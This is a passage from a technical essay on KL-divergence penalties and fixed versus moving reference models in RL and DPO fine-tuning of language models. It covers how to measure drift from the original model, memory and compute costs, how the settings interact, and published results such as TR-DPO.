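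A biased fixed penalty can still be useful. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on arithmetic puzzles with a sampling policy that lagged by up to 20 updates. Training was unstable without a KL penalty, but $k_1$ in the reward and $k_3$ in the loss each stabilized it with $\beta$ at only 0.005. They add that regularly resetting the reference can close the performance gap between training with and without the penalty, though doing so gives up the fixed target.

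### What a developer can measure

Since the settings no longer guarantee the model's distance from the original model, a developer has to measure it. The simplest way is to estimate the KL divergence by averaging $d$ over fresh samples. This works with any training algorithm, provided that the comparison is with the original model and not a later reference.

Noise in this average is manageable with enough responses. If each token's log-ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2 nats, the total for a 1,000-token response has a standard deviation of about 6.3 nats. An average over 16 responses then has a standard error of 1.6 nats, which is too noisy to guide a single update, but averaging over 1,000 responses reduces it to 0.2 nats. In simulations by Tang and Munos, $k_3$ estimated the divergence more accurately than $k_1$. For long responses, $k_3$ is better computed for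 each token and then summed, because $e^{-d}$ for a whole response is usually close to zero. This typically puts $k_3$ about 1 nat below $d$, with rare, enormous values making up the difference.

Any limit on KL divergence, including a limit on its average, can allow large relative changes in the probabilities of rare responses. The harmful response that rose from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-6}$ adds only 0.000014 nats. Averaging over prompts can also hide a large divergence on a few of them. If the divergence is 100 nats on one prompt in 1,000 and 1 nat on the rest, the average is 1.1 nats.

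Looking at the largest log-ratios is more informative. Choose a threshold $L$ and split the harmful responses into those with $d \le L$ and the rest. The first group's total probability is at most $e^L p$, so

$$P(\text{harm}) \le e^L p + P(d > L).$$

If $n$ samples contain none with $d$ above $L$, then $P(d > L)$ is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. This check covers every kind of harm for which the reference model's rate $p$ is known, including those that the developer's tests of the trained model would miss. But 30,000 samples can only show that the rate is below about one in 10,000, plus the term for $p$, whereas exact training at $\beta = 0.1$ would keep a one-in-a-billion event below about one in 45,000 with no further sampling.

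For specific responses, the developer doesn't need to sample, because a language model can compute the probability of any given text without generating it. The developer can compare the probabilities of known harmful responses under the trained and original models. This would immediately reveal the rise from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-6}$, whereas sampling would need about three million responses for a 95% chance of producing that response once. The comparison covers only the wordings tested, and the same harmful content can be worded in many other ways.

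## What does keeping both penalties cost?

Keeping both penalties usually adds little computation, because the reference model processes each finished response only once. The larger drawbacks are extra updates and a second setting to tune. The fixed target can also limit how much a policy improves if it starts from a weak model. Papers on moving the reference model report sizable gains, but the best comparison between that approach and simply lowering $\beta$ covers only training on fixed data.

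### Memory and computation

A frozen reference model needs no gradients or optimizer state, so with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, it takes 14 GB of memory. Training a policy of that size with Adam, the usual optimizer, takes about 112 GB for weights, gradients and running averages, so the reference model adds about an eighth to that.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives a higher figure for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on a fixed dataset of preferred and rejected responses. It says the reference model doubles the memory and the forward passes. The number of models does double, but total memory less than doubles. Because the dataset and the reference model never change, a trainer can also compute the reference log-probabilities once, store them and unload the reference model.

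With fresh samples, the trainer can do the same for each batch. The proximal term needs log-probabilities under $\pi_t$. Sampling already produces these, but many trainers recompute them because sampling software rounds differently from training software. The proximal center needs its own copy in memory only if it differs from the sampling policy, as in Nash Prox.

Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as a forward pass. Sampling a response and training on it once therefore takes about as much as four forward passes, and the reference model adds a fifth. If PPO trains on each batch four times, the reference model raises the total from 13 to 14. Running time usually increases by less, because the reference model processes a whole response in parallel while sampling produces one token at a time. The reward model can require far more computation than the reference model.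 In the HelpSteer2 experiments of He and colleagues, the reward model had 70 billion parameters and the policy had 7 billion.

| Method | What generates each token | Extra reference passes | What the trainer can store for the gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO or GRPO with a reference penalty | Current policy | One per response | Each token's log-probability under both models |
| INPO | Current policy | One per response | One number per pair |
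| DAR | Current policy | One per response | One weight per response |
| Nash-MD-PG | Current policy for one response, both models for its opponent | One per pair | The first response's reference log-probability |
| IPO-MD | Both models, for both responses | None | One number per pair |

He et al. timed five methods on the helpfulness task, using two GPUs. DAR took 12.54 minutes, compared with 12.69 for RLOO, 12.85 for GRPO and 14.10 for PPO, which also trains a value model. Fine-tuning on the best of four responses, with neither penalty, took 11.79. They describe these figures both as minutes per batch and as the shortest time between checkpoints, so the ratios are safer to use than the times. DAR took 6% longer than fine-tuning but also made four gradient updates per batch instead of one, so the reference pass probably added less than 6%.

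### Sampling from the mixture

To sample from a geometric mixture of two models, a trainer has to run both models at every token and keep a separate cache of earlier tokens for each. Munos and colleagues point out that the trainer can't instead pick one model at random and let it write the whole response, which would work for an ordinary average of the two models' probabilities.

For a pair of responses, Nash-MD-PG makes three generating passes per token position and one scoring pass, while INPO makes two of each. Both make four passes in total, but Nash-MD-PG makes more generating passes, which are slower. Fast sampling software also usually runs only one model at a time. This helps explain why Tiapkin and colleagues judged Nash-MD too slow for their language-model experiment.

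INPO and DAR use the mixture as a center without sampling from it. Both sample responses from the current policy and need only the log-probabilities of those responses, because the mixture's normalizing constant cancels in INPO's loss and rescales every weight equally in DAR's. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* presents sampling only from the current policy as a practical advantage over Nash-MD.

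Munos and colleagues also tried an opponent that needs fewer computing resources, a single network whose parameters are a moving average of past ones. With an averaging weight of 0.999, the trained policy lost 55.5% of comparisons against self-play and 60.9% against Nash-MD-PG with a mixture weight of 0.125. Self-play performed better and needs even fewer resources, so there is little reason to use the moving-average opponent.

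### How many more updates?

After $t$ exact updates with a constant reward, the exponent has reached a fraction $1-\lambda^t$ of its final value. Reaching 90% therefore takes

$$t = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln(1+\beta\eta)}$$

updates, rounded up. The last column gives the number of chained updates with the same $\eta$ that reach the same policy.

| $\beta\eta$ | Proximal center's share, $\lambda$ | Updates with both penalties | Chained updates |
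|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 50% | 4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 6 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 11 | 4 |
| 0.111 | 90% | 22 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 232 | 90 |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 2,304 | 900 |

When the steps are small, a run with the fixed penalty takes about 2.6 times as long as a chained run stopped at the right moment. In the worked example with three responses, 90% of the exponent gives about 99% of the possible gain in the objective, so few developers would need to go much further. INPO's settings correspond to the row for 0.5, and its three iterations would reach about 70% of the final exponent.

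In theory, more updates don't require many more samples. Suppose the errors in the reward estimates are independent between batches and their variance is inversely proportional to batch size. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the moving average has a nineteenth of the variance of a single estimate. Each batch could then be a nineteenth of the size needed for a single jump to the optimum, and 22 such batches would use only 16% more samples than the jump. Otherwise, the extra updates add only the fixed overhead of each update, such as loading weights into the sampler.

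### A second setting to tune

He and colleagues searched five penalty weights for PPO and six for GRPO. The ranges they list give 20 combinations of total weight and share for DAR and 25 for Dual-PPO, so a full search over both settings takes about four times as many runs.

A developer can avoid most of this by choosing $\beta$ first, based on the largest acceptable departure from the reference model, and then tuning only $\eta$ for stability. With exact updates, $\eta$ doesn't affect the target. But some methods have settings that change the target and the step together. The table shows what happens to $\beta$ when a developer tries to make training more cautious.

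| Method's settings | Change meant to shorten the steps | Effect on $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta$ and $1/\eta$ | Double $1/\eta$ | None |
| INPO: $\beta$ and the total weight | Double the total weight | None |
| DAR: total weight and share | Double the total weight | Doubles |
| RSPO: step size and relative weight | Halve the step size | Doubles |

In the last two rows, a change made for stability halves the final exponent, and the developer may mistake the lower reward for slow training. The opposite change, halving DAR's total weight to speed up training, is more dangerous because it squares the density-ratio limit even though the share on the original model looks the same.

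This also makes searches hard to interpret. Across DAR's 20 combinations, the weight on the original model ranges from 0.005 to 0.45. Four pairs have the same weight on the original model and differ only in the proximal weight. For example, a total of 0.1 with a share of 0.3 and a total of 0.3 with a share of 0.1 both give the original model a weight of 0.03. Comparing such pairs would isolate the effect of the proximal term. He et al. instead varied one setting at a time, which changed the target in every run.

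### When the original model is weak

The limit that keeps harmful responses rare also keeps good ones rare. With rewards from 0 to 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, a response that the reference model gives once in a million samples can't exceed a probability of 2.2% under the optimal policy, however good it is. A developer would have to lower $\beta$ to 0.072 to let it reach 50%, which would also allow an equally rare harmful response to reach 50%.

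*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this a stale reference model and says that the penalty grows as the policy improves until it dominates the loss and prevents further improvement. With exact training, however, improvement stops only where any further gain in reward would be smaller than $\beta$ times the added KL divergence, so a developer who still wants more reward at that point has set $\beta$ too high.

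The evidence that real training loses reward this way is mixed. Lambert and colleagues found that even a small penalty lowered the reward for their terminal agents, and Shah and colleagues reported that regularly resetting the reference can recover the lost reward. But in preference games, INPO and RSPO scored higher with the fixed term than without it.

### Training with a moving reference

The largest set of results comes from Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, who modified DPO and two related methods. DPO's loss for a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$ is

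$$-\log\sigma(\beta g), \qquad g = \log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)},$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. In their version, TR-DPO, a hard update copies the policy into the reference model every so many steps. A soft update moves the reference model's parameters part of the way toward the policy's at every step. In both cases the reference model becomes a proximal center, and training has no fixed target.

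The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. KTO is a related loss function that weights losses more heavily than gains.

| Starting model and its score (%) | Method | Fixed reference (%) | Soft updates (%) | Hard updates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 8.5 | DPO | 18.2 | 27.3 | 27.7 |
| Base, 8.5 | IPO | 14.4 | 29.5 | 28.1 |
| Base, 8.5 | KTO | 14.2 | 14.7 | 16.5 |
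| Instruct, 24.9 | DPO | 40.3 | 43.5 | 42.8 |
| Instruct, 24.9 | IPO | 35.6 | 43.6 | 42.6 |
| Instruct, 24.9 | KTO | 33.1 | 37.9 | 41.3 |

Moving the reference raised every score, by up to 15.1 points. If a weak original model were the main problem, the Base model should have gained more than the Instruct model. It did with DPO and IPO, but with KTO the Instruct model gained more. The scores for fixed references come from an earlier paper whose setup Gorbatovski and colleagues replicated, so differences in training code may explain part of the gap. The gains were smaller on Arena-Hard, where the Instruct model trained with DPO scored 32.4% with hard updates and 32.6% with a fixed reference.

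The results on narrower tasks were less consistent. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Pythia models with 2.8 to 12 billion parameters on dialogue and summarization, and had GPT-4 compare 500 pairs of answers for each setting. Hard updates won more often than they lost against the corresponding fixed-reference method in 15 of 18 comparisons, but soft updates did so in only 10 of 18. At the soft setting used for these models, the reference is less than one gradient step behind the policy if successive steps are similar, so the loss barely limits how far the policy moves, either from the original model or within an update.

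### Would a lower β do as well?

If training is exact and each round between hard updates runs to completion, $k$ rounds reach the same optimum as a single run with a fixed anchor and penalty weight $\beta/k$, as in iterative MMD with a constant reward. For example, three rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ and a single run at $\beta = 0.033$ end at the same policy, with the same density-ratio limit of $e^{30R}$. A developer can calculate that limit from the single run's penalty weight, but one who resets the reference also has to count the rounds.

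Gorbatovski and colleagues tested this reply for offline training. They trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on dialogue at several values of $\beta$, with fixed and moving references, and measured each policy's KL divergence from the original model. GPT-4 rated answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The two kinds of training scored about the same at small divergences. As divergence grew, quality fell earlier with a fixed reference, while the moving reference reached a higher peak. The researchers conclude that lowering $\beta$ is not enough.

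This comparison is fairer than DAR's reward-KL plot because every method has the same axis. It is still a small test, with one model, one judge and update settings chosen partly for their scores on the same ratings. Gorbatovski and colleagues also initially write the KL divergence with the original model first. If the plot uses that order, it gives little weight to responses that the original model rarely produces.

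A moving reference can't improve on the exact reward-KL frontier, so the result more likely reflects a weakness of DPO on fixed data. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between two responses, so training can lower the probability of both and raise the probability of responses outside the dataset. This happened with DPO in a toy problem that Gorbatovski and colleagues ran 100 times, while TR-DPO reduced the probability of responses outside the dataset.

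They suggest the cause is that the loss flattens as the gap grows, which makes early mistakes hard to reverse. When $\beta g$ reaches 4, for example, the pair's weight in the gradient has fallen from 0.5 to 0.018, and a reset restores it to 0.5. A policy trained on its own samples would encounter many of the stray responses and could correct them, so the advantage may not hold in online training.

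These experiments also didn't include a version with both penalties, which would keep the original model as a fixed target and add a recent center, so we can't tell whether the gain came from using a recent center or from dropping the fixed target. The policies with the best ratings were also farther from the original model, which matters to a developer who relies on tests of that model.

The closest evidence for online training comes from DAR, which varied the original model's share. Its results suggest that a small $\beta$ can recover much of the lost reward, but it had no runs with a reset reference for comparison.
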